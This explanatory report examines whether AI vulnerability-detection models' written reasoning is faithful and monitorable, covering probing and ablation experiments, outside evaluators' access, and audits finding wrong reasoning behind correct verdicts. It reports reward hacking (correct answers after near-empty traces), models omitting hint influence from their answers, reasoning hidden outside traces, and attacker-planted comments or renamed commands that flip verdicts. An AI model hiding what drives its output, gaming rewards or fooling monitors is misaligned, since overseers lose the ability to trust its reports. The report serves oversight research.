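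A vendor may show all of the trace, part of it, or none. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ranks what an inspector might see, from closest to the model's computation to furthest from it: the activations, the raw trace, a summary of the trace, and an explanation written for the user. Each step can lose information. If the raw trace included the possibility that the address belonged to a software supplier, a summary might leave that out and make the verdict look more certain than it was.

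It is also plausible, and most analysts would accept it, but false reasoning can be plausible too. Li and colleagues gave 200 code-analysis tasks to DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight reasoning model. One of its answers included the false claim that null characters hidden in a piece of text would make a C program set aside too little memory and overflow it. In C, a null character marks the end of a text. The function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character, so the overflow cannot happen that way. A jury of three OpenAI models unanimously accepted the analysis despite having the reference answer, but two human reviewers rejected it.

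The claims in the invented trace are correct. The script does download a program and make it start at login, and these are good grounds for the verdict. An analyst can confirm this by reading the script, without knowing anything about the model.

The trace is not faithful, because the verdict changes after the rewrite even though the download and the login setting are still there. An attacker who writes `iex` will evade detection, and an administrator's harmless installer will trigger an alarm if it contains `Invoke-Expression`, perhaps with a plausible explanation.

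Whether the trace is monitorable depends on who is reading it and what they want to detect. Li and colleagues' definition requires the reader, a person or another model, to detect the property more accurately than a simple baseline on held-out cases, so a single script cannot settle the question. Someone reading the traces for several hundred scripts like this one might do well at identifying the dangerous scripts, but would learn nothing about when the model had relied on a command name if the traces never mentioned it.

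A reader can also misjudge a trace for reasons unrelated to its faithfulness. Li and colleagues used a jury of GPT-5.4, a smaller version of it and the older GPT-4.1 to grade each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the trace, the tested model's answer and the reference answer. It matched the human grade on 42% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses, while grading every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%. The researchers expect newer models to do better.

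In another of their experiments, DeepSeek-14B sometimes switched from a right answer to a wrong one when the question claimed that an expert endorsed the wrong one. A monitor with access to the trace correctly identified whether the model had switched in all 22 test cases, but the trace wasn't needed, because a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well.

### Evidence about what happens inside

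A correlation between a pattern in the activations and the property of interest is the weakest evidence for a claim about a model's internals. Li and colleagues trained probes, simple models that predict a property from another model's activations, to detect whether DeepSeek-14B's trace contained steps such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the researchers recorded the activations while DeepSeek-14B was processing its own trace again, and classifiers given only the text did about as well. The results show that the activations contained information about the trace, but they don't show that the model used that information to reach a verdict.

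Ablation tests whether a model depends on a component, or on a direction in its activations, by removing it and running the model again. If the score falls, the removed part was necessary for that score on that input. "Removing" usually means replacing the activations with zero or with their average over many inputs. The average is often safer, because zero can put the network into a state it never reaches in normal use and so cause damage unrelated to the question.

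Any interference can change some verdicts, so ablation needs a control. Li and colleagues replaced the part of the activations along one probe's direction with its average, and the verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. Doing the same with each of five random directions changed between 5 and 11 verdicts. The probe's direction changed only four more verdicts than the most disruptive random one, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). This is modest evidence that the direction contributes to the verdict.

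Patching tests whether something is enough to produce an effect. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the invented script with `Invoke-Expression` and the same script with `iex`. They save a component's activations from the original script's run and copy them into the run on the rewritten script. The share of the difference that this restores is:

*R* = (*d*_patched − *d*_rewritten) / (*d*_original − *d*_rewritten)

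The two scores are 3.0 and −1.2, so they differ by 4.2. A patch that raises the rewritten script's score to 0.9 has an *R* of 0.5. If *R* is 1, the copied activations were enough to restore the original score, given everything else the network was doing in that run.

Li and colleagues used this measure to look for the place in DeepSeek-14B where an expert's supposed endorsement takes effect. In seven tests, they copied activations from runs without the endorsement into runs with it. An initial scan seemed to find promising places, but these failed on new cases. The researchers say this does not rule out a compact mechanism. The influence may be spread across many parts of the network, or the methods may have been too limited to find where it takes effect.

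A component can be sufficient without being necessary, usually because there is a backup pathway. Suppose that when `Invoke-Expression` is present, two attention heads, A and B, each carry that information to the final position, where a feed-forward block adds 4.2 to the score. The results of ablation and patching depend on whether the block responds to either head alone or only to both together.

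| Experiment | Score if either head is enough | Score if the block needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Original script, no change | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Original script, remove A | 3.0 | −1.2 |
| Original script, remove A and B | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Rewritten script, patch in A | 3.0 | −1.2 |
| Rewritten script, patch in A and B | 3.0 | 3.0 |

If either head is enough, removing A changes nothing because B takes over, and an inspector using only ablation would wrongly dismiss A. If the block needs both heads, patching in A alone changes nothing, even though removing it would reverse the verdict. Testing components in groups solves this in principle, but Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, which form 523,776 pairs and even more groups of three, so researchers need a way to choose which groups to test.

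### Three levels of support

Even a clear result from ablation may not support the explanation that someone wants to give. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, audits models that read records of employees' activity and flag unusual days. The explanations point to features, directions that a sparse autoencoder has learned from the activations. Angdembay distinguishes three levels of support for them:

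1. A feature is associated with incidents if it is more active on days of misuse than on other days.
2. The model depends on the feature if changing it changes the model's predictions.
3. The explanation is supported if that dependence is specific to the behaviour it is meant to explain and holds up against the comparison and assumptions declared for it.

In the invented case, an inspector might find a feature that is more active on malicious scripts, which is an association, and label it "downloads a hidden program". When the inspector removes the feature, the score falls from 3.0 to 0.4, so the model depends on it. But if the feature represents the name `Invoke-Expression`, removing it will lower the score of an administrator's harmless installer just as much. The label then fails at the third level, although both earlier results were real.

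An explanation can also fail if another edit of similar size has the same effect. There are many such edits, so an experimenter who picks the control after seeing the results can find one that favours the explanation. Angdembay therefore wants auditors to decide in advance how they will choose the control. The detector in the audit depended on its selected features, but no more on days of misuse than on matched normal days. Even the third level would not show that a feature represents malicious intent.

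### What each method needs

Inspectors can have roughly four levels of access. They may have only the text of past answers, or they may be able to query the model repeatedly with inputs of their choice. Some services also return output probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next token. The fullest access is to the weights (also called parameters), which let an inspector run the network and read or change its activations.

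| Method | What the inspector examines | Access needed | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking written reasoning | The trace's claims, compared with the code, script or log | Text output | Are the stated reasons true, and do they support the verdict? |
| Testing the trace's influence | The verdict after a change to the prompt or the trace | Repeated queries; a way to insert an edited trace for some tests | Does the verdict depend on the trace, or on something it leaves out? |
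| Input attribution by rewriting | The verdict after a change to part of the input | Repeated queries; output probabilities to see small effects | Which parts of the input mattered? |
| Input attribution by gradients | How the score responds to tiny changes in each token's numbers | Weights | To which parts of the input is the score most sensitive? |
| Probing | Activations | Weights | Can someone read a given property from the internal state? |
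| Component tracing | Attention heads and feed-forward blocks, using ablation and patching | Weights | Which components produce the verdict? |
| Learned features | Activations, rewritten by a sparse autoencoder | Weights, and many inputs to train the autoencoder | Which learned patterns are active, and does the score depend on them? |
| Questioning and replaying an agent | Its commands, their results, its traces and its later answers | Activity logs; repeated queries and a copy of the environment for replay | What did the agent do, and would it act differently if something changed? |

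Someone with only the text of the invented answer could confirm that the stated reason was true and would see no sign of a problem. A tester who can query the model repeatedly can expose the problem without access to the weights. Changing `Invoke-Expression` to `iex` flips the verdict, but the tester has to think of trying that change. A tester with the weights might find the command name straight away using gradients, and could then use component tracing to show how the name affects the verdict.

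Suppose another rewrite lowers the score only from 3.0 to 0.5, which means the probability of "malicious" falls from 95% to 62%. If the service returns output probabilities, a tester can see this drop in one query. If it doesn't, the tester could run each version 100 times, provided answers are sampled in proportion to their probabilities. About 95 answers would be "malicious" for the original and 62 for the rewrite, with a standard error of about 5 for the second count. Models that write a trace before the verdict need repeated runs even if the service returns probabilities, because the verdict's probability depends on the trace.

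### Who has the access

Open-weight models such as Cisco's Foundation-Sec allow every method in the table. Foundation-Sec takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, a common format, so it fits on a single large graphics processor. The downloaded file doesn't change, so a second team can repeat an experiment on the same network. Li and colleagues ran their internal experiments on open-weight models, as did Angdembay.

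With a closed model, an outside researcher can usually only send queries, and may see only a summary of the trace or no trace at all. Davies and Bearman (2026) write in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that developers hold back raw traces because competitors could train their own models on them and because a trace sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. The second reason is especially important for a model that writes exploits.

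Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly disclose five things:

- access for qualified outsiders to raw traces and to details of the model's architecture
- how easily a person can follow the traces, on a scale from 0 to 4
- scores on a range of faithfulness tests
- the share of harmful behaviour that gets past the developer's monitors
- how much better a monitor does with the trace than with the model's actions alone

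They then checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three fully reported the last item but only partly reported the other four. Davies and Bearman are encouraged that at least one developer has reported each item, but this counts partial reports. The developers also define and measure the properties differently, which makes their models hard to compare. Most of the figures come from the developers' private tests, which outsiders cannot repeat because they do not have the traces.

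These disclosures have still included bad news. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, the general model behind GPT-6 Cyber, is substantially harder to monitor than its earlier models and can do many more tasks without writing a trace. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon, which it offers to defenders through Fairwind, is also harder to monitor than its predecessors, although its traces are still legible.

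News reports suggest that Astra uses a "looped" transformer, a design that allows more reasoning inside the network before the model writes anything. OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. Davies and Bearman ask for details of the architecture because a model with a design like this could still produce a readable trace while doing more of its reasoning outside that trace.

### Outside assessors

A few outsiders see much more than customers do. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and raw traces. METR describes this pilot in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and reports that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

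In October, Anthropic gave METR broader access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users. The company wants evaluators to examine that material and publish reasoned conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Some information, including the model's architecture, remained off limits. That exclusion may not be total, since Davies and Bearman quote Anthropic as saying it would generally try to share architectural information highly relevant to a risk assessment.

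Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Redactions can remove much of the evidence behind an assessment even when the assessor is free to publish its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence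 had been redacted, and it lists the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they still have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, the AI safety company Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. One of their four questions, about monitorability, is whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

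METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using training records, monitoring data and copies of the model saved at different stages. Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks to review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the models' internals during training, which is the task closest to the internal methods in the table. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings.

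Publication terms differ between assessors. The commentator thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say if OpenAI declines to confirm it. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

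In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but critics say these arrangements fall well short of that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessments' scopes are very narrow and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff also have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

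Even if METR finds little misbehaviour in one training run, OpenAI's other models may have learned different habits. The announced tasks concern alignment and monitoring, and none involves checking whether a Cyber model's reasons for calling code vulnerable are true or faithful, so a Daybreak customer who wants to know would have to start by rewriting the code and querying the model again.

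## Checking a model's written reasoning against the code

Researchers have used two standards to check a model's written reasoning against the code. The first is whether the explanation identifies the flaw that the program's developers later fixed, and the second is whether every claim in the explanation is true of the code. For example, a model might correctly explain that nothing limits the length of a name copied into 64 bytes of memory, then make a false claim about what another function does with that name. That explanation meets the first standard but not the second. Under both standards, researchers have found a good deal of wrong reasoning behind correct verdicts.

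### Explanations compared with the known flaw

When developers fix a vulnerability, the difference between the old code and the new shows what was wrong, so researchers can check a model's answer against it. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, ranging from small versions of Llama to Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 228 samples consisted of 114 human-verified CVEs and the patched version of each. Each model answered a basic prompt and another that named a CWE category and asked whether the code had a flaw of that type.

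OpenAI's GPT-5 then used the known cause of each flaw to judge whether the model's explanation was right. Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) rested on reasoning that was invented or identified the wrong cause. An earlier version of the paper gave the share as 36.4%. All ten models came out in 2025 or earlier, so neither figure is a good estimate for the strongest models of late 2026.

In one example, the flaw was in a call to `strncpy`, a C function that copies text up to a maximum length. The model's explanation described that call as safe and attributed the flaw to `sprintf`, which writes formatted text without any limit. `strncpy` is safe only if the programmer gives it a correct length, but the mistake is understandable because programmers learn early that `sprintf` is dangerous and `strncpy` is the careful choice. A developer who trusted the explanation would have rewritten the wrong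 line and left the flaw in place.

Lu and colleagues score such a case as a missed flaw, even though the verdict was right. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) use the same strict standard in *VulInstruct*, taking it from an earlier framework called CORRECT. Their system gives a model written lessons from past vulnerabilities before the model analyzes new code. It outperformed every method they compared it with but found and correctly explained only 37.7% of the flaws in PrimeVul, a widely used collection of vulnerable functions.

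*DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026) measured the same thing on 100 Python vulnerabilities with three more recent models, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7. Between 26% and 55% of the correctly flagged functions had a flawed explanation, depending on the model and on how much of the program it could see. When DeepSeek-V3.2 saw only the function itself, it flagged 39 of the 100 vulnerable functions and explained 23 of them correctly. When a second model searched the rest of the project for it, it flagged 80 and explained 36 correctly, a gain of 41 correct verdicts but only 13 correct explanations. *DREA* counts an explanation as wrong if it describes a plausible flaw other than the documented one, so some of the explanations counted as wrong may have identified real problems that nobody had recorded.

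### How the reasoning goes wrong

Lu and colleagues read 400 reasoning traces and sorted the errors into 12 kinds. One is looking in the wrong place first. Four are misreadings of the code: where data travels, which branches run, what happens within a function, and what happens between functions. Another four are logical errors, such as ignoring a check that would refute the conclusion, or mistaking a suspicious-looking feature for the cause, as in the `sprintf` case. The remaining three are inventing code that does not exist, building a far-fetched attack from weak clues, and padding. Misreadings and logical errors were the most common, and misreadings often led to logical errors.

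A misreading can be hard to spot because most of the reasoning around it is true. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a C loop that starts at position `start` and runs while `str[i] != 0 && i < len`. C evaluates the two conditions from left to right, so the program reads `str[i]` before it checks that `i` is within the text. If `start` lies beyond the end, the first read is out of bounds. In several runs, older versions of Google's Gemini called the read safe because of the check `i < len`, which does compare the position with the length but runs only after the read.

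Models have particular trouble with missing protections. In one of Sun and Meng's cases, a function checks whether the user has permission to publish, then publishes a draft document. The function doesn't pass the draft to the check, so the check establishes only that the user may publish in general, which the project's default policy allows anyone to do. A model that reads only this function can correctly report a permission check but wrongly conclude that the code is protected. The evidence of the missing protection is in other files, where similar functions pass the draft to the check. The models' failed explanations often cited "insufficient input validation", whatever the flaw was. This explanation is hard to refute because much vulnerable code could validate its input better.

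Models' explanations also change when code is rewritten in ways that preserve its behaviour. Lu and colleagues tested the models on 100 pairs of programs they had rewritten in this way. The F1 score for correct reasoning fell by an average of 26.7 points under the basic prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 69.1% to 22.9%. Naming the type of flaw in the prompt reduced the average drop to 14.5 points. The rewrites did not change the cause of any flaw, so a model that had followed what the program does should have given the same explanation both times.

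### Making each step cite the steps before it

To reduce these errors, Lu and colleagues trained models to write their reasoning in a form that exposes gaps. Their method, DAGVUL, treats an explanation as a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of steps with arrows from each step to the ones that depend on it and no loops. The first steps may contain only facts copied from the code. Later steps draw inferences, and each must cite the earlier steps it uses and name the kind of analysis involved. The final steps either confirm a flaw or conclude that a path through the program is safe. In the paper's notation, where pa(*v*) stands for the steps that *v* depends on, a step *v* may come next only if:

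pa(*v*) ⊆ {*v*₁, …, *v*ₜ₋₁}

The paper illustrates this with a program that calls a function named `is_safe` and then copies user input into a 100-character buffer. The facts include the buffer's size, the copy, and the code of `is_safe`. The inferences include that the buffer holds 99 characters plus the final null character, and that `is_safe` looks only for `../`, which attackers use to reach other folders, and never checks the length. These steps support the conclusion that an input of 100 or more characters without `../` overflows the buffer. A model that relied on the function's name could not write the same graph, because the step about `is_safe` has to cite the function's code.

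The training follows the outline of Cisco's last two stages. The researchers gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 the known flaw and had it write out steps leading to that flaw, discarding answers that copied the description too closely. After turning the results into graphs, they had 8,157 examples for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning came next, with a reward made of two parts:

*R* = *w*₁ × (every path reaches a conclusion) + *w*₂ × (the conclusion matches the known flaw)

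A program checks the first part and DeepSeek-R1 judges the second. Neither part checks whether the steps in between are true, so a model could earn the full reward with a well-connected graph that reaches the right conclusion through a false claim. As with TitanCA, the training rewards explanations that fit a known answer. The structure still helps a human reader, who can go straight to a step that looks doubtful and see what depends on it.

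In the headline result, DAGVUL's 8-billion-parameter model scored 78.90% on reasoning F1, against 76.11% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both had the prompt that names the type of flaw, and Claude also had similar past cases to consult. The test set contained 57 vulnerable functions and 57 patched ones. With *TP* for flaws correctly found and explained, *FP* for false alarms and *FN* for misses, the score is:

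*F*₁ = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

Each model found and explained 43 flaws and missed 14. DAGVUL's model raised 9 false alarms and Claude raised 13, giving F1 scores of 78.90% (86/109) and 76.11% (86/113). A difference of four false alarms is too small to rank the models, and an earlier version of the paper had the order reversed, with DAGVUL at 75.47%. DAGVUL's model is notable for matching Claude despite its small size, although it was trained specifically for this task and Claude was not. The tests were mostly on C and C++ code, so the result may not carry over to other languages.

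### Language models as judges

All of these counts rely on one language model to judge another. Such judges do fairly well when they are given the correct answers. Two members of Lu and colleagues' team checked GPT-5's decisions by hand and found error rates of 9% and 1.5%, depending on which decisions they checked. Errors at those rates could move the 30.3% by several points but would not eliminate the problem. Sun and Meng had two experienced security researchers independently label 50 explanations. Their judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with one researcher 96% of the time and with the other 94%, while the researchers agreed with each other 92% of the time.

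In a third check, from *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge agreed with human experts on 48 of 50 findings. The judge rejected the other two, which the experts had accepted. Errors in this direction make a model's reasoning look slightly worse than it is.

Li and colleagues' jury of OpenAI models did much worse, even with the reference answers, probably because it had the harder task of grading a whole analysis. The judges described here mainly had to decide whether an explanation identified a particular known flaw, and an explanation can do that while still containing false steps. There are also no reference answers when a model reports a flaw that nobody knew about, which is the case that matters most to a user.

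Sistla and colleagues tried replacing the judge with a logic program. A language model translates an explanation into formal statements, such as "this variable has no value when the program reaches line 5", and the logic program checks whether the conclusion follows from them. The method validated the reasoning for 13 of 20 memory errors and caught 6 of 8 wrong judgements about whether two pieces of code were equivalent. The researchers left checking whether the statements are true of the code to future work, so the method can accept a valid argument whose premises are false.

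### A right verdict on the wrong line

In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) also check the premises, and they do so without an answer key. Their system, VERA (Vulnerability Explanation Reasoning Auditor), mainly targets memory-handling mistakes such as use after free (CWE-416), in which a program releases a block of memory and then keeps using it. The block may hold other data by then, and an attacker who controls that data can sometimes take over the program.

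The running example is a function that evicts an entry, `e`, from a cache. The model's verdict, "vulnerable", is right, but its reasoning goes wrong at the third step.

| What the code does | What the model recorded | What the code supports |
|---|---|---|
| Gets `e` from `cache_lookup` | `e` is allocated | A reasonable starting point |
| Tests `if (!e)` | The path splits in two | Correct: the entry may not exist |
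| Calls `cache_remove` | `e` is now freed | Nothing shown says that this call frees memory |
| Reads `e->refs` | Use after free | An ordinary read, as far as the code shows |
| Frees `e->name` (line 13) | Nothing | The memory holding the name is freed |
| Frees `e` (line 14) | Nothing | `e` is now freed |
| Uses `e` again (line 16) | Nothing | The real use after free |

The model's claim that `cache_remove` frees the entry is a guess based on the function's name, but removing an entry from a cache might only take it off a list. Someone who believed the explanation could move the read of `e->refs` above the call, and line 16 would still use freed memory.

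### Where "approximately 60%" comes from

Hu and colleagues began by manually auditing 64 pairs of functions, each pair made up of a function with a use-after-free flaw and its fixed version. They write in the abstract that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but their table of audit results does not include that measure. The closest figure is 61%, the share of Claude Sonnet 5's external claims that were wrong. An external claim is one about code or conventions outside the excerpt, such as what `cache_remove` does.

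Sonnet 5 made external claims in 44% of its responses. If each of those responses counts once, about 27% of all its responses (0.44 × 0.61) contained a wrong external claim. The paper's text also gives figures of 55% and "up to 80%", neither of which is in the table. The abstract's 60% therefore seems to be a share of one model's external claims that was mistakenly presented as a share of all correct verdicts. Until the researchers publish the calculation, the table's figures are safer to cite.

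Even if the abstract's wording were accurate, the two teams looked for different errors, so the gap between the 60% and Lu and colleagues' 30.3% doesn't show that reasoning has become worse or that one team was twice as thorough. An explanation that identifies the right flaw but includes an invented detail passes Lu and colleagues' test and fails Hu and colleagues'. One that makes only true statements but points to the wrong line fails Lu and colleagues' test and passes Hu and colleagues'. The two studies also used different models, and the audit covered a single type of flaw, while the other study's dataset spans 149 CWE types.

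### A record that a program can check

Ordinary prose makes errors like the one about `cache_remove` easy to miss. VERA therefore asks the model for a Structured Reasoning Record, a form with four blocks:

- **Scope:** the variables that matter, their starting states, the operations on them, and any aliases (different names for the same memory).
- **Trace:** each path through the function, and each change of state along it.
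- **Property audit:** for each type of flaw, whether the model found it and why.
- **Conclusion:** "vulnerable" or "safe", with the condition that the code violates.

Allocating memory puts a variable in the allocated state, and freeing it moves the variable to the freed state. Using a freed variable is a use after free, and freeing it again is a double free (CWE-415). If a variable is still allocated when the function ends, the program may have leaked the memory (CWE-401). When two variables refer to the same block, freeing one changes the state of both. In the cache example, the record must tie the move from allocated to freed to a particular operation. It names `cache_remove`, so a checking program can look for evidence that this call frees anything.

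Other researchers have tried to improve reasoning by giving it a fixed form. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) presents a template for deciding whether two patches are equivalent, which requires the agent to state what each patch changes and trace every test before concluding. In *Strengthening Human-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Integrity in LLMs via a Structured Prompt Framework*, Zhou, Adeseye and colleagues (2026) used prompts that required models to cite measurements before calling network traffic an attack. They report that reasoning quality improved by up to 40% in smaller models. The two people who graded the reasoning agreed closely, but they had also helped to write the prompts.

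### Eight stages, and a test of the judge

VERA checks a finished record in eight stages, each for one kind of error. Programs do most of the checks by parsing the code and comparing it with the record. Language models do the two checks that depend most on interpretation.

To test how well the stages work, Hu and colleagues used mutation testing, a technique from software engineering. They took records from Claude Sonnet 5, preferring ones in which VERA had found no errors, and deliberately introduced flaws, for instance by deleting a step or reversing the verdict. Because they knew which flaws they had introduced, they could count how often the right stage detected them. The test used 2,768 altered records across five types of flaw.

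| Stage | Error it looks for | Main checker | Injected errors caught, by type of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missing or invented variables and operations, or wrong starting states | Program | 53–68% |
| 2 | Assumptions that the code does not support | Language model | 20–100% |
| 3 | Paths that the record never declared | Program | 100% |
| 4 | Steps placed in code that can never run | Program | 44–91% |
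| 5 | Steps left out of the trace | Program | 59–71% |
| 6 | Changes of state that are wrong or out of order | Program | 100% |
| 7 | Aliases missed or invented | Language model | 17–100% |
| 8 | A verdict that contradicts the record | Program, with a language model for the wording | 100% |

The ranges for stages 2 and 7 are wide mainly because three different language models acted as judge. Mistral Large caught at least 90% of the unsupported assumptions, while GPT-4.1 caught between 20% and 47%. This weakness is important because stage 2 is meant to catch guesses like the one about `cache_remove`. Stages 1 and 6 would also catch that error, since the record leaves out lines 13 to 16 and attaches a change of state to a call that does not justify it. The paper's text gives a detection rate of 91.5% for stage 5, well above anything in its table.

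Language models that went through the same eight stages without the programs did worse overall. GPT-4.1 caught at most half of the injected errors in changes of state, and on one undamaged record it reported a hallucinated step that existed in neither the record nor the code. Mistral Large caught nearly everything, but its false alarm rate reached 26%, compared with at most 5% for the programs.

The comparison somewhat favours VERA, because an undeclared path is an error that a program can easily find. To show that the injected errors were realistic, Hu and colleagues had three language models list the mistakes they found in 3,000 ordinary records. All but 21 of the 41,365 mistakes fitted the eight categories. This is good evidence that the categories are broad enough, but weaker evidence of how common each mistake is, because the three models disagreed widely about frequency and Hu and colleagues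 themselves argue that such judges are unreliable.

### What VERA found in real reasoning

Hu and colleagues then ran VERA's more reliable stages on records from six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and smaller open-weight models. Reasoning errors were about as common in records with correct verdicts as in those with incorrect ones. Wrong changes of state appeared in 39% of records in both groups, and the verdict contradicted the record in 64% of the correct group and 59% of the incorrect one. In one record, Sonnet 5 set a variable to null, used it in the next step, and then reported that the code never uses a null variable.

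The researchers conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons. But some of these errors may come from filling in the form. A model could analyze a function well and still enter inconsistent values across four linked blocks. If so, errors would be equally common whether or not the verdict was right, as the researchers found. Having people check both the prose and the record a model produces for the same function could separate the two explanations.

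The same doubt applies to the claim that an ordinary language-model judge misses 87% of the errors VERA finds. VERA checked the structured records, while the judge checked the models' separate free-form explanations, so some errors in the records may not have appeared in the explanations. The figure also counts everything VERA flags as a true error, though no person checked those flags at scale.

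The results for pairs of functions are more convincing. In 32.3% of 777 pairs, a model's records for the vulnerable and patched versions had exactly the same errors at every stage. A model that followed the code closely should have reasoned differently about the patched version. All six models also called 103 safe functions vulnerable, while all six missed only 37 real flaws. The models often seem to react to code that resembles a vulnerability and then write a trace to match.

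VERA checks only an excerpt of the program, usually a single function. This limitation is clearest when a program fails to release a resource, such as an open file (CWE-772). Models flagged 75% of the functions with this flaw and 73% of those without it, so their verdicts barely distinguished the two. The line that releases the resource is often in a different function, and models tend to treat it as missing when it is outside the excerpt they are given. When a record depends on code outside the excerpt, VERA can only warn that the context is missing. It covers five types of flaw in how C and C++ programs handle memory and other resources, and would need new rules to cover the draft-publishing flaw.

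A record that passes all eight stages may still be unfaithful. VERA would approve a correct trace of the cache entry through lines 14 and 16 even if the model had reached the verdict "vulnerable" as soon as it processed the word `free`.

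## Whether written reasoning reveals what drives the model

Foundation-Sec's training showed that a security model can reach an answer without using its written reasoning. While the reward depended only on the final answer, the model gave correct answers after reasoning traces that contained as little as the word "No", and it sometimes left out the tags that should enclose a trace. Yang and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the trainers wanted.

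The training calculation also favoured short traces. GRPO in its original form averages over the tokens of each response, so it reinforces each token of a correct response much more strongly when the response is short. If a correct response has an advantage of +1.2, each token gets a weight of 0.06 when the response is 20 tokens long, but only 0.0012 when it is 1,000 tokens long. Yang and colleagues explain the effect confusingly. They write that the loss, the quantity training tries to reduce, falls as the output gets longer, which would favour long responses, but they too conclude that the model will prefer short ones, all else being equal.

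The team's format penalty rules out answering just "No", but 200 varied words about a harmless function, followed by the right CWE number, would still earn the full reward. The finished model beats the version without traces on Cisco's multi-step questions, but the two had different training after the first stage, so the gap doesn't show how much the traces contribute. To find out, a tester has to keep the model fixed and change what it reads or writes.

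### Planting a hint

In the most common test, the tester asks a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the tester checks whether the model acknowledges this in its trace. In a security version, the tester could take the function that copies a user's name into 64 bytes and add a comment that an attacker could also plant, such as "security team has confirmed the length check". If the verdict then changes from "vulnerable" to "safe" but the trace covers only the copy, the trace has probably left out what drove the verdict.

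*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions from academic benchmarks. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer in the question's metadata. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, a little over a quarter of the runs with a hint. In those cases, the share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did.

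These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. For hints that gave the user's opinion, agreement between methods was sometimes barely better than chance. A gap of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

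In a cruder keyword count, acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. The gap could also arise because final answers are shorter and leave most things out. A customer who sees only the final explanation will usually not learn about the hint.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young describes an earlier experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If security models behave similarly, their traces will be least informative about shortcuts that usually work, such as judging a function by its name. The test also covers only influences the tester thought to plant. The most capable recent models often ignore planted hints, which leaves few changed answers to examine.

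### Editing the trace

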